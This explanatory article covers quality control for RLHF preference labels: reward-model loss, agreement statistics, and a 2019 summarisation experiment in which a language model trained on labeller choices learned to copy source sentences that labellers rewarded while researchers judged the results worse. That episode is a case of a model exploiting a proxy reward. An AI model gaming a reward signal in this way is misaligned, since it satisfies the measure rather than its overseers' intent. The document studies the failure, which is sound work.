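# Quality control for crowdsourced preference labels: agreement with researchers, choice of labellers and the effect of instructions

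## How labellers' choices train a reward model, and how agreement is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for tasks where they can recognise a good output but cannot write a formula for one, such as summarising a post faithfully or answering a question helpfully. They pay people, called labellers, to compare two or more outputs for the same prompt and pick the best. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks, and the developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Since this training depends on the labellers' choices, developers need to know whether labellers choose as intended. They usually check by having two people judge the same comparisons and counting how often they agree, although this count is easy to misinterpret.

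### From one choice to a trained model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Labellers compared two short summaries of each post. Before reading the post, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean on its own, which brought out ambiguities that someone who already knew the post might miss. They then marked their preference on a nine-point scale, from confident that summary A was better to confident that B was.

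Most of the detail in a labeller's grade is discarded before training. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, reports that almost everyone reduces graded answers to pairs of one chosen and one rejected output. "Chosen" means only that the labeller preferred that output of the two shown, so a pair can go into the data even when both outputs are poor.

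The reward model is itself a language model with a changed final layer, so that it returns a single number, the score r, for a prompt and an output together. For each comparison the training procedure computes a loss, a measure of how badly the two scores predicted the labeller's choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Applying it to the difference between the two scores gives the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the chosen output.

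| Score gap, chosen minus rejected | Predicted probability of the labeller's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all comparisons. This pushes the chosen output's score up and the rejected one's down, most strongly where the model had ranked the two in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to every score would not change it. This let Stiennon and colleagues shift their scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

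The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical method for turning the results of paired contests into scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They liken it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. If 80% of labellers choose A over B and 20% choose B, the loss is lowest when σ(gap) = 0.8, which is a gap of about 1.4. The gap depends only on these proportions, so it would be the same whether the 20% misclicked or sincerely preferred B.

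Some projects show labellers more than two outputs at once. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an earlier OpenAI project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labellers to pick the best of four, partly so that they could judge several answers after reading a long prompt once. The predicted probability of the labeller's pick is e^r for that output divided by the sum of e^r over all four, and the loss is again minus the logarithm of that probability.

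The last step needs no labeller. The language model in training, known as the policy, writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in both OpenAI projects) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. What the algorithm maximises is the score minus a penalty:

R = r(output) − β log[π(output) / π₀(output)]

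where π(output) is the probability of that output under the current policy, π₀(output) its probability under the model before this training, and β the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text that labellers actually compared, since the reward model's scores for anything else are guesses. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons and then ran each of their main policies through a million summaries. No person judged those million summaries as training went along, so any habit that labellers share, good or bad, can shape all of them.

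### Who does what

A labelling project usually has three parties. Researchers design the task, write the instructions and train the models. A labelling company recruits and manages the labellers, who make the choices. Some researchers also hire labellers directly.

Ziegler and colleagues left most of the quality control to a company, Scale AI. They gave it a few lines of instructions for each task and about 100 example comparisons of their own. Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted labellers, had them judge a large number of comparisons, and kept those on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these comparisons into the work of a larger pool of freelancers as check questions with known expected answers. It tracked each freelancer's record, varied the share of check questions according to its confidence in that person, and removed those who did badly.

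This design has two weaknesses. The expected answers came mainly from the trusted labellers, so if that group had misunderstood the task, a freelancer could pass every check and still judge differently from the researchers. The check questions also used outputs of the original model, so as training changed the policy, the real work stopped looking like the checks and an attentive freelancer could tell them apart.

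Stiennon and colleagues were much more closely involved in the labelling. They first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few labellers and discussed disagreements, and only then drafted instructions for a larger group. Recruits were paid to train on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only recruits who reached a minimum speed and a minimum level of agreement with them. During the main work, about 10 to 20% of each labeller's questions came from a pool that others also answered, and the researchers occasionally did the task again to compare answers. They also checked for labeller drift, a gradual change in the criteria people apply. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from one fixed model and human-written ones, so a change in how often labellers preferred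 the model's summaries would have indicated drift.

Commercial labelling since then has been larger in scale and less visible to the public. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes contracts in which the buyer and the data company agree on long instructions full of corner cases, and the data then arrives in weekly batches. In his example, a contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the data from early batches than from later ones. Outsiders rarely see the instructions. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Much of the public evidence on how labellers behave therefore comes from a small number of research papers, some of them several years old.

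### Counting agreement

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same output. They may be two labellers, two researchers, or one of each, and "70% agreement" means little unless the reader knows which. The rate also depends on how ties are handled. Stiennon and colleagues left out every comparison on which either person was indifferent, which removes some of the hardest cases from the count.

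Even someone who never reads the outputs will agree with a careful judge some of the time. With two options a random chooser agrees on 50% of comparisons, with four on 25%. Chance-corrected agreement takes this into account by expressing agreement above chance as a share of the most that anyone could gain:

(observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose two people agree on 60% of their comparisons. With two options, their agreement corrected for guessing is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20, on a scale where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. With four options, it is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47. To reach 0.47 with two options, they would have to agree on about 73% of comparisons. In the four-way experiment, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, which is therefore comparable to two-way rates in the seventies. The correction removes only the effect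 of guessing. Picking the best of four may also be harder than picking the better of two, and no formula adjusts for that.

When outputs appear in random order, the chance rate of agreement is one divided by the number of options. This doesn't hold for many yes-or-no ratings, because people give one answer much more often than the other. If two people each mark 90% of outputs as harmless and choose which ones at random, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common chance-corrected measure, estimates the chance rate from how often each person uses each answer. In this example kappa would be zero, because the two people agree only as often as expected by chance.

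All these figures are imprecise when the sample is small. If the true agreement rate is 70%, an estimate from 100 comparisons has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so a labeller who scores 66% and one who scores 74% may well be equally good. Reducing the standard error to one point takes 2,100 comparisons, and researchers seldom have time to label that many themselves.

### What an agreement rate implies about accuracy

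Agreement is a stand-in for accuracy, which nobody can observe directly when a task has no answer key. A short derivation connects the two. Assume that every comparison has a better output, that one person picks it with probability a and another with probability b, and that neither person's mistakes depend on the other's. They agree if both pick the better output, which happens with probability ab, or if both pick the worse one, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The expected agreement rate is the sum:

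ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two people who are each right 80% of the time therefore agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of comparisons. (With four options two mistaken people need not make the same mistake. If wrong picks spread evenly over the three worse outputs, the second term shrinks to a third.)

Correcting the two-option formula for chance gives (2a − 1)(2b − 1), the product of each person's accuracy above chance. Neither factor exceeds 1, so two people who both do better than guessing cannot agree more often than the less accurate of them is right. Two people who are each right about 82% of the time agree on about 70% of comparisons, so a 70% agreement rate does not necessarily mean that the labeller gets 30% wrong.

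Labellers are usually judged against how often researchers agree with each other, because mistakes by either side limit agreement. If researchers each pick the better of two outputs 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree with one another on 74.5% of comparisons. A labeller of the same skill will also agree with them on 74.5%. A labeller who never makes a mistake will agree on only 85%, since the researchers are wrong on the rest, so no honest labeller could reach 95%. Labeller–researcher agreement slightly above researcher–researcher agreement doesn't necessarily indicate a problem, because the labeller may be more accurate than the researchers.

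The two agreement rates can be compared fairly only if they come from the same kind of comparison. Two outputs of the same model are often nearly equal in quality, so people agree on them less often. For their main figure, Stiennon and colleagues used only comparisons between summaries from a single model, for which they had the most labels of their own. People must also judge independently. When these researchers had discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time, but this doesn't show that discussion improved their judgement.

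### Random error and systematic difference

The assumption that mistakes are independent carries most of the weight, and how well it holds depends on what kind of mistake labellers make.

Random error favours neither output. It occurs when a tired labeller misreads a sentence, or when two summaries are so close that the labeller has to guess. Collecting more labels reduces it. If three labellers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues saw such a gain, from 72% agreement with researchers for single labels to 77% for the majority of three. Given 72% agreement both among labellers and between labellers and researchers, independent errors would predict 78%, so much of the disagreement on that task may well have been random. Christiano and colleagues built random error into the reward model's predictions by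 assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The predicted probability of any choice then never rises above 95%, which limits the effect of a misclick on an obvious comparison.

A systematic difference is a consistent gap between what labellers reward and what researchers want. In the four-way experiment, for instance, some labellers seem to have checked whether a summary copied its source, because that was a quick test of accuracy. Collecting more labels does not close this kind of gap, and it makes agreement among labellers misleading.

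An example with invented numbers shows how far off the formula can be. Of 100 comparisons, 70 are ordinary, and each labeller picks the output the researchers want on 80% of them, with independent errors. In the other 30, one summary copies whole sentences, and every labeller prefers it while the researchers want the other. Each labeller therefore matches the researchers on 56 of the 100 comparisons. Yet any two labellers agree on about 78, because they always agree on the 30 copied cases. From that 78% agreement, the formula would estimate that each labeller is right 87% of the time. Taking the majority vote of three labellers would raise the true figure only to 63%, and no number of extra labellers could raise it above 70%.

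Labeller–researcher agreement would reveal the problem, since it would be 56% if the researchers applied their own standard without error. This is why it is worth measuring as well as agreement among labellers. But it only detects differences between the two groups, so if the researchers also wrongly favoured copied sentences, none of the agreement rates would reveal the problem. Training the reward model would not correct the error either, because the loss is the same for a consistent habit as for a considered preference.

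The calculation treated the researchers' choice as correct. Ziegler and colleagues point out that their comparisons had no clearly correct answer, and that honest people, themselves included, weigh a summary's faults differently. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, ask whether disagreement among labellers is noise or signal, and whether workers given a set of preferences to apply follow those or their own values.

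The answers depend on what labellers are for. One view is that they stand in for the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that is good "according to our judgments" and hired labellers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. On this view, a labeller who disagrees with the researchers has generally made a mistake. Another view is that labellers' own judgement counts, perhaps because they resemble the model's users or belong to groups that the model will affect. Researchers may then need to learn from labellers who consistently disagree with them. Stiennon and colleagues also take this view in the same paper, arguing that where people might disagree about what a model should do, the labellers should include members of the groups it will affect.

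## A 2019 experiment in which labellers and researchers wanted different summaries

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model to write summaries that paid labellers would choose. The labellers usually chose the model's summaries over human-written ones. But the model had mostly learned to copy sentences out of the text, and the researchers thought the human-written summaries were better. The team published its instructions, its agreement rates and an account of what went wrong. Scale AI, the company that managed the labellers, also published an account, so outsiders can follow this case more closely than most.

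### The task and the instructions

The team started with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and trained it on four tasks. In two, it continued a passage of fiction, and labellers picked the happiest of four continuations in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. In the remaining two, it summarised Reddit posts in one task and news articles from CNN or the Daily Mail in the other, using up to 75 tokens (words or pieces of words), and labellers picked the best of four summaries. About 5,000 choices were enough for each fiction task, while the main summary models used 60,000.

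The instructions for Reddit posts described a good summary as one that is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own. They listed one fault, which was including information that doesn't appear in the text. The instructions for news added a second, quotations that don't appear word for word in the article. Neither version mentioned copying. (Elsewhere in the paper the researchers write that they also told labellers to penalise redundancy, but the printed instructions contain no such line.)

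Both faults concern material from outside the source, so a summary made of copied sentences avoids them automatically. It may still miss the important points, but a labeller can only tell by reading the whole text. Besides these few lines, labellers had the researchers' example comparisons to learn from.

### What the trained models did

The researchers compared the original GPT-2 with three trained versions. One had learned to imitate the human-written summaries in the dataset (supervised training), one had learned only from labellers' choices through reinforcement learning, and one had gone through both kinds of training in turn. The researchers also judged accuracy themselves on 30 texts of each kind, counting a summary as accurate if the source supported every statement in it.

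| Summaries from | Sentences copied whole, Reddit | Sentences copied whole, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised training only | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| People | 1% | 3% | no count | no count |

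Three labellers then compared pairs of summaries for each of 1,024 Reddit posts and 1,024 news articles, and the majority decided. Labellers preferred summaries from the model trained only by reinforcement learning to human-written ones on 96% of posts and 84% of articles. They also preferred them to summaries from the model with both kinds of training, on 80% of posts and 74% of articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human-written summary on 97% of posts and 89% of articles, and to the summary from the model trained only by reinforcement learning on 55% and 60%.

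The trained model copied selectively. Its news summaries began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". On Reddit the rate fell from 28% to 0.2% when the post opened with a greeting or a filler word. The original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the model may not have learned this from the labellers' choices.

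The same pool of labellers made the training choices and evaluated the final summaries. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous", because a high score shows that the model has learned what labellers reward, but not necessarily that they reward the right thing. The researchers often labelled outputs themselves during the project, but they felt uneasy about publishing the results and reported only the accuracy counts. In OpenAI's blog post about the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), they write that they found the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message, but they don't report how often they preferred these summaries.

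### Why labellers preferred copies

One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The original GPT-2 occasionally copied a sentence, and those sentences were usually true, while much of what it composed itself was false. Labellers who picked the copies would have been following the researchers' instructions, and training would then have made copying more common. The accuracy counts support this explanation. On Reddit posts, the copying model was accurate 26 times out of 30 and the model with both kinds of training only 11 times, a gap too wide to be explained by the small sample. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or joined sentences that did not belong together.

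Accuracy does not explain as well why labellers preferred copies to human-written summaries, if those were accurate too. The researchers therefore suspected that some labellers were using a shortcut, which OpenAI describes as "if the summary copies, then select it". Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much quicker than judging whether a paraphrase is faithful and complete, and labellers want to work fast.

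The evidence for the shortcut is indirect, because the team inferred it from the labellers' preferences and published no direct test. Some of the human-written summaries may also have lost because they were worse. The news summaries came from the highlights that news sites print beside an article. Stiennon and colleagues later examined cases in which their own labellers strongly preferred the first three sentences, and found that many of the highlights left out a key point or added new information. The people who wrote the Reddit posts also wrote the summaries, and they could easily mention something the post had left out, which is a fault under the instructions.

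The shortcut is more plausible for Reddit than for news. An article's first sentences often summarise it, and the follow-up project's labellers also liked them. In the same project, simple copying from Reddit posts did poorly with labellers whom the researchers had trained closely. Labellers of the news summaries must also have been responding to something other than copying, because they preferred the article's first three sentences to the trained model's summaries 60% of the time, even though 98% of the sentences in those summaries were copied.

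### What the agreement rates show

After training, the researchers checked how good the labels had been. For Reddit summaries and for happy continuations, two of the researchers answered 100 comparisons that five labellers had also each answered. The corrected columns adjust for the 25% agreement that guessing would give.

| Who is compared | Reddit summaries | Corrected | Happy continuations | Corrected |
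|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labellers | 46 ± 2% | 0.28 | 38 ± 2% | 0.17 |
| A researcher and a labeller | 38 ± 5% | 0.17 | 44 ± 5% | 0.25 |
| Two researchers | 61 ± 5% | 0.48 | 62 ± 5% | 0.49 |

On both tasks, labellers agreed with researchers far less often than researchers agreed with each other. Careless work could explain this, and so could a different idea of what makes a good answer. If labellers wanted the same thing as researchers and only made more mistakes, they should have agreed with researchers more often than with one another. They did on happy continuations, agreeing with researchers 44% of the time and with one another 38% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with one another 46% of the time and with researchers only 38% of the time. A criterion that labellers shared and researchers did not would produce this pattern.

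On its own, the reversal is weak evidence. The paper does not explain its ± figures, but they are almost certainly standard errors, since 100 comparisons at 61% agreement have a standard error of 4.9 points. The 8-point gap on summaries then has a standard error of about 5.4 points. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in seven.

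Using all three rates gives a stronger test. The rule that corrected agreement is the product of two people's accuracy above chance also holds with four options, if wrong picks spread evenly over the other three. So if labellers and researchers have the same target and make independent mistakes, the corrected agreement between them should be:

√(researcher–researcher × labeller–labeller)

For Reddit summaries this is √(0.48 × 0.28) = 0.37, which corresponds to 52% before correction. The observed rate of 38% is 14 points lower, or about two and a half standard errors, which is moderate evidence of a systematic difference. For happy continuations the formula gives √(0.49 × 0.17) = 0.29, or 47% before correction. The observed 44% is well within the margin of error, so random mistakes can account for the disagreement.

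That conclusion depends on whether the paper's main text or its appendix is right. The main text gives 38% for sentiment and 46% for Reddit summaries as the agreement between researchers and labellers, while the appendix gives these figures for pairs of labellers. If the main text were right and the appendix had swapped the two rows, the shortfall would appear on sentiment and disappear on summaries. The appendix is probably right, because a margin of 2 points requires about 600 comparisons, and labellers answered far more shared questions than researchers did.

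Even then, the calculation cannot show which group is the unusual one, because two researchers who had worked on the task together could share a quirk. The prediction also depends on both groups finding the same comparisons hard. If they did not, the predicted agreement would be lower.

These figures also don't confirm the copying explanation. All 100 comparisons were between outputs of the original GPT-2, which copied only about 4% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries. If each summary had three sentences and the copies fell at random, only about a third of the comparisons would have contained a copied sentence. Whole-sentence copying was therefore probably not the main part of any criterion labellers shared on this sample. The team published no agreement rates for the trained model's summaries, in which copied sentences were very common.

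The two tasks also show that agreement among labellers can be a poor guide to the results of training. Labellers agreed with each other less about happy continuations than about summaries. Yet training on 5,000 of their choices about continuations produced a model that the same labellers preferred to the original 88% of the time, while the researchers disliked the result of training on summaries.

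### Why the checks did not catch it

According to Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019), the company designed its check questions to remove malicious and under-qualified labellers while leaving room for human preference. It kept only questions on which its trusted labellers almost all agreed, which made the checks reliable but easier than the real work. The checks could catch a labeller who guessed, but one who preferred copied sentences could pass them all unless some questions had a copied summary as the wrong answer.

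In one of the fiction tasks, for example, the most descriptive continuation was usually also the longest, so labellers could pass the checks by always picking the longest option. This was faster, so they earned more. Scale AI noticed after an audit showed a drop in quality and the average time per task fell, and it added check questions on which the longest option was wrong. Fixing the summary checks in the same way would have required questions on which a copied summary was wrong. Scale generated its checks from the original GPT-2, which seldom copied, so few such questions would have arisen by chance. Someone would have had to notice that labellers were favouring copied summaries and write the questions deliberately.

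Scale had one check that could have detected labellers using a different criterion from the researchers. Every day, labellers redid a small sample of comparisons that the researchers had answered, and an alert went out if the results were worse than expected. But the researchers often disagreed among themselves, so even excellent labellers would have scored low. The small sample also made it hard to tell a change in criteria from normal daily variation in scores.

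### Live collection against batches

The researchers blame much of the trouble on speed. They collected labels while the policy was training. Labellers compared summaries written by the current policy, and the researchers used these comparisons to retrain the reward model 19 times during a run. They gathered three quarters of the labels collected during training in its first half. If labels ran short, training paused until more arrived.

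They had good reason to do this, because a reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike any that labellers have compared. Labellers preferred the live-trained model's summaries on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, compared with those of a model trained on the same number of labels for the original GPT-2's output. Live training made almost no difference on the fiction tasks. The gain on summaries is hard to interpret because labellers would also have preferred a model that had learned their habits more thoroughly.

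Scale AI could not use its usual safeguards because the OpenAI project collected labels live. On most projects, Scale had several people work on each task, held back finished batches while it learned more about the labellers, and redid work it did not trust. The OpenAI project needed answers within 30 minutes, at about 5,000 labels an hour, so Scale returned each answer after only one person had labelled the task. By the time Scale identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's choices, and the policy might have changed in response. Deleting the labels later would not undo those changes. The team often discovered a fall in quality only after a training run had finished, and it also found a software bug that reversed the sign of the reward only after the run had ended.

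It is unclear whether speed caused the copying. The team had expected live collection to be essential, so it used the same fast turnaround even for experiments that did not need it. It therefore had no results from slower, more careful labelling to compare. Careful labellers with the same instructions might still have preferred copied summaries for their accuracy.

Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting labels in batches in future work. Labellers first compare outputs of the original model. The researchers train a reward model on those choices, then hold it fixed while they train the policy. Labellers next compare outputs of the new policy, and the cycle repeats. The reward model is still trained on the kind of text the policy now writes, but the labelling company has time to review answers before the researchers train on them. The researchers can also study each component separately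 when something breaks.

Collecting labels in batches has since become common. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), lists repeated rounds of training among the requirements for getting the most out of human data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a project that gathered a large preference dataset through a vendor. The researchers kept each queue of work in a training phase until labellers had passed at least 85% of its attention tests. They removed more than 350 people who failed several checks, and during the main phase they asked for a written reason for 28% of the choices. A half-hour deadline for returning labels would have left little time for any of this.

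*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) still finds a benefit in live collection. It reports that performance improves as the interval between batches shrinks, but that training new models from scratch each time requires more and more computation. Its method instead updates the reward model and the policy a little at a time as choices arrive. This reduces the computation needed, but somebody still has to review the labels.

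Some companies avoid paid labellers. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in language model, trains its code-suggestion model on whether users accept or reject the suggestions, and releases new versions throughout the day. Unlike paid labellers, users don't have to hurry through a queue or pass check questions. Unwanted behaviour still gets into the training. Cursor describes catching one case in a related model through monitoring and then changing the reward.

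### Asking questions that are easier to agree on

The other proposal was to change the question, because a labeller picking the best of four flawed summaries has to decide whether a missing point is worse than a clumsy sentence or a small error. In an earlier version of the task, labellers gave ratings from 1 to 10, which caused other problems. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, people could sometimes get past the checks by giving nearly everything a 7 or an 8, and the ratings drifted as the model changed.

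Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it. This would make it easier to tell careful labellers from careless ones, because two people who disagree about which problem matters most may still agree that each has found a real one. It would also make copying less useful as a shortcut, because a labeller has to read the post to notice that an accurate summary leaves out its main point. But written criticisms take longer than a click, and they do not by themselves rank the summaries. The researchers would still have to decide how much an omission matters compared with an error to turn the criticisms into a reward.

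## The view that labellers should reproduce the researchers' judgement

When OpenAI returned to summarisation after the 2019 experiment, its researchers set out to make labellers judge summaries as the researchers would. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls the thinking behind this the extension model, in which labellers extend the researchers' beliefs or preferences to cases the researchers have no time to decide. Under this model, a labeller who is unsure should choose what the researchers would choose, and researchers who think a label is wrong have no reason to let it stand.

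### The case for a standard set by researchers

A reward model can only learn a standard that someone has applied to examples, so somebody has to decide what "better" means. Researchers who tell labellers to use their own judgement still choose the labellers, the prompts and the question. Under the extension model, they also tell labellers what they want. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens that faithfully convey a post to someone who can read only the summary. Other people might reasonably want a summary that makes them curious enough to open the post. Labels based on that preference would train a model for a different purpose, even though the labeller would not be wrong about summaries in general.

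There are far too many cases for researchers to apply the standard to each one themselves. The training data for the Reddit summaries took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and later projects needed more. For InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2022 to follow users' instructions, labellers ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four outputs gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the rankings contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, less any ties. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 models in 2023. A research team can judge a few hundred comparisons carefully, explain its choices, and check whether other people make the same ones.

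An agreed standard also lets researchers check labels. If a labeller disagrees with them, the disagreement is an error that training can reduce, whereas it would only show a difference in taste if labellers were reporting what they liked. Coyne argues that this is why check questions with answers written by the researchers belong to the extension model. Taking a majority vote and treating the minority as noise also makes sense, because the labellers are all trying to apply the same standard.

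Another argument concerns responsibility. Coyne warns that a company might credit a model's behaviour to its labellers' expertise, or to their role as representatives of the public, while its own staff control who gets hired, what the instructions say and which answers count as correct. Labellers who decided very little would then seem partly to blame for harmful outputs. A company that openly tells labellers to apply its own standard cannot shift the blame in this way. This argument supports being open about who sets the standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is good.

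The case for this view is strongest where researchers understand the task at least as well as labellers do. Anyone on the team can judge a summary of a Reddit post about a bad date, but they may not know whether a joke would offend people in Manila or whether a medical answer is correct. Coyne's account allows for this, because researchers may want the model to follow something other than their own judgement, such as the medical evidence or a community's own sense of what is offensive. Labellers who apply that preference should know medicine or the community, and it hardly matters whether they resemble the researchers.

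### Whose preferences InstructGPT followed

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to OpenAI's. They set the standard by writing the instructions and answering labellers' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

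In context, this sentence is closer to an admission than to the statement of purpose Coyne takes it for, since it is one of four caveats about who had shaped the model. The other three are that the labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, that OpenAI customers wrote most of the prompts, and that those customers were not typical of the people the model might affect. Ouyang and colleagues add that they do not claim that researchers, labellers or customers are the right source of preferences. So they describe extension as something that happened in their project, without recommending it.

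The right label also depended partly on what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. Labellers had to work this out from the prompt, and a researcher reading it had no better information. InstructGPT therefore fits the extension model only in the broader sense, in which researchers decide that the user's intention matters and labellers try to infer it.

Even so, labellers who followed their instructions perfectly would not always have applied the researchers' own priorities. The instructions for the training data put helpfulness first, but those for the final evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness first. According to the paper, the team made this choice because these were what it really cared about.

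### How Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers

In their work on Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues went further than most in treating labellers as an extension of the researchers' judgement. They made two changes after the 2019 project. They sent out comparisons in large batches, which removed the half-hour deadline, and they worked closely with the labellers throughout.

The researchers drafted instructions only after comparing summaries themselves and discussing disagreements with a few labellers. This order helps because people often find out what they want from a summary only when choosing between two. A team that writes its instructions first has to guess which cases will be difficult.

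The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style, but gave no firm rules for trading one against another. Labellers were to learn this from practice and feedback, so much of the standard had to be taught in training rather than written down.

Recruits came from Upwork, a freelancing website, and from two labelling companies, Scale AI and Lionbridge. During training they saw the researchers' choices on some comparisons and the reasons for them. The reasons probably helped more than the choices, since a recruit who learns that a summary was worse for leaving out the writer's question can look for that fault in a summary of any post, not only of similar ones.

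The researchers paid labellers by the hour, which removed the incentive to rush that had distorted some choices in 2019. But they required recruits to meet a minimum speed, which still put some pressure on people who wanted to read slowly.

The researchers defined a summary's quality in terms of a reader who has only the summary, so labellers wrote down their interpretation of each summary before reading the post. The paper calls these notes "naive interpretations". Someone who has just read the post knows who "she" is and what the argument was about, so a confusing summary seems clear to them. Writing the interpretation first also forced labellers to read each summary for its meaning, which makes it harder to choose between summaries just by checking for copied sentences.

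The researchers used the shared questions to estimate the quality of each labeller's work and showed labellers the cases where they had disagreed. Labellers could discuss hard comparisons in a chat room, come to office hours or sometimes talk to a researcher by video. The researchers dismissed the labellers who performed worst.

When the researchers repeated the task themselves, they also used the results to interpret labellers' stated confidence, since one person's "fairly sure" can be as reliable as another's "certain". For each labeller, they estimated the confidence level above which that person's choices should agree with the researchers' 80% of the time. To choose between reward models, they tested them only on choices above that level.

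The procedure seems to have changed how labellers judged. In 2019, labellers' agreement with researchers on Reddit summaries was 0.17 after correction for chance. In the new project, it was 0.54 on the comparisons the team studied most closely. Researchers' agreement with each other was 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in the new project, and it should have risen too if the comparisons had simply become easier.

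Between the two projects, the team changed the pay, the deadline, the instructions, the training and the number of summaries on the screen. It did not test these changes one at a time, so the evidence does not show which one was responsible. Stiennon and colleagues also report that the process took so much labeller and researcher time that they could not collect an equal amount of high-quality human-written summaries for comparison.

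### What 77% and 73% mean

Stiennon and colleagues report several agreement rates, and they come from different sets of comparisons. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Comparisons | Labeller and researcher | Two researchers | Two labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of summaries from one supervised model | 77 ± 2% | 73 ± 4% | not reported |
| All the training data | 73 ± 3% (estimate) | not reported | 72% |
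| Final evaluation on Reddit posts | 73 ± 3% | not reported | 73 ± 2% |

On the pairs from one supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other. The agreement formula turns these rates into accuracies. If two equally accurate researchers agree 73% of the time, then

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.73

which gives a = 0.84. A labeller with accuracy b agrees with such a researcher on 0.84b + 0.16(1 − b) of comparisons. Setting this equal to 0.77 gives b = 0.90. Taken literally, the labellers applied the researchers' standard more accurately than the researchers did.

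The gap of 4 points has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it may not exist. If researchers truly agreed with each other 77% of the time, both groups would be right 87% of the time. If researchers agreed 81% of the time, two standard errors above the measured rate, they would be right 89% of the time and labellers 84%.

The other rates also suggest that the two groups were about equally accurate. Labellers who were right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would agree with each other on 82% of comparisons. The actual labellers agreed on 72% of the training comparisons. The training comparisons were a different and possibly harder set, so the two figures don't strictly contradict each other. But applying the formula to the two rates for the training data alone gives an accuracy of 83% for labellers and 85% for researchers. The rates for the final evaluation give 84% for both.

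All these accuracies are probably too high, because the formula assumes that every comparison is equally hard. Suppose that half the comparisons have an obvious answer and the rest are so close that people choose at random. Two people agree on all the obvious ones and half the close ones, so they agree 75% of the time. The formula converts this into an accuracy of 85%, but each person picks the better summary only 75% of the time.

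"Accuracy" here means only agreement with the researchers' standard, including any mistaken habits they shared. That is acceptable on the extension model, where the aim is to reproduce the researchers' judgement, but other evidence is needed to show whether the summaries were good.

Labellers may still have a small advantage. They spent many more hours on the task than the researchers did. They had also seen explanations from the team and may have ended up close to its average opinion. A person near the average can agree with each researcher more often than two researchers with strong personal tastes agree with each other.

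Agreement varied much more with the difficulty of the comparison than between the two groups. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same policy after reinforcement learning, written with a setting that makes word choice more random. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest, which were between a supervised model's summary and a human-written one. The weakest labellers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, and the best labellers agreed with them about 85% of the time on the easiest.

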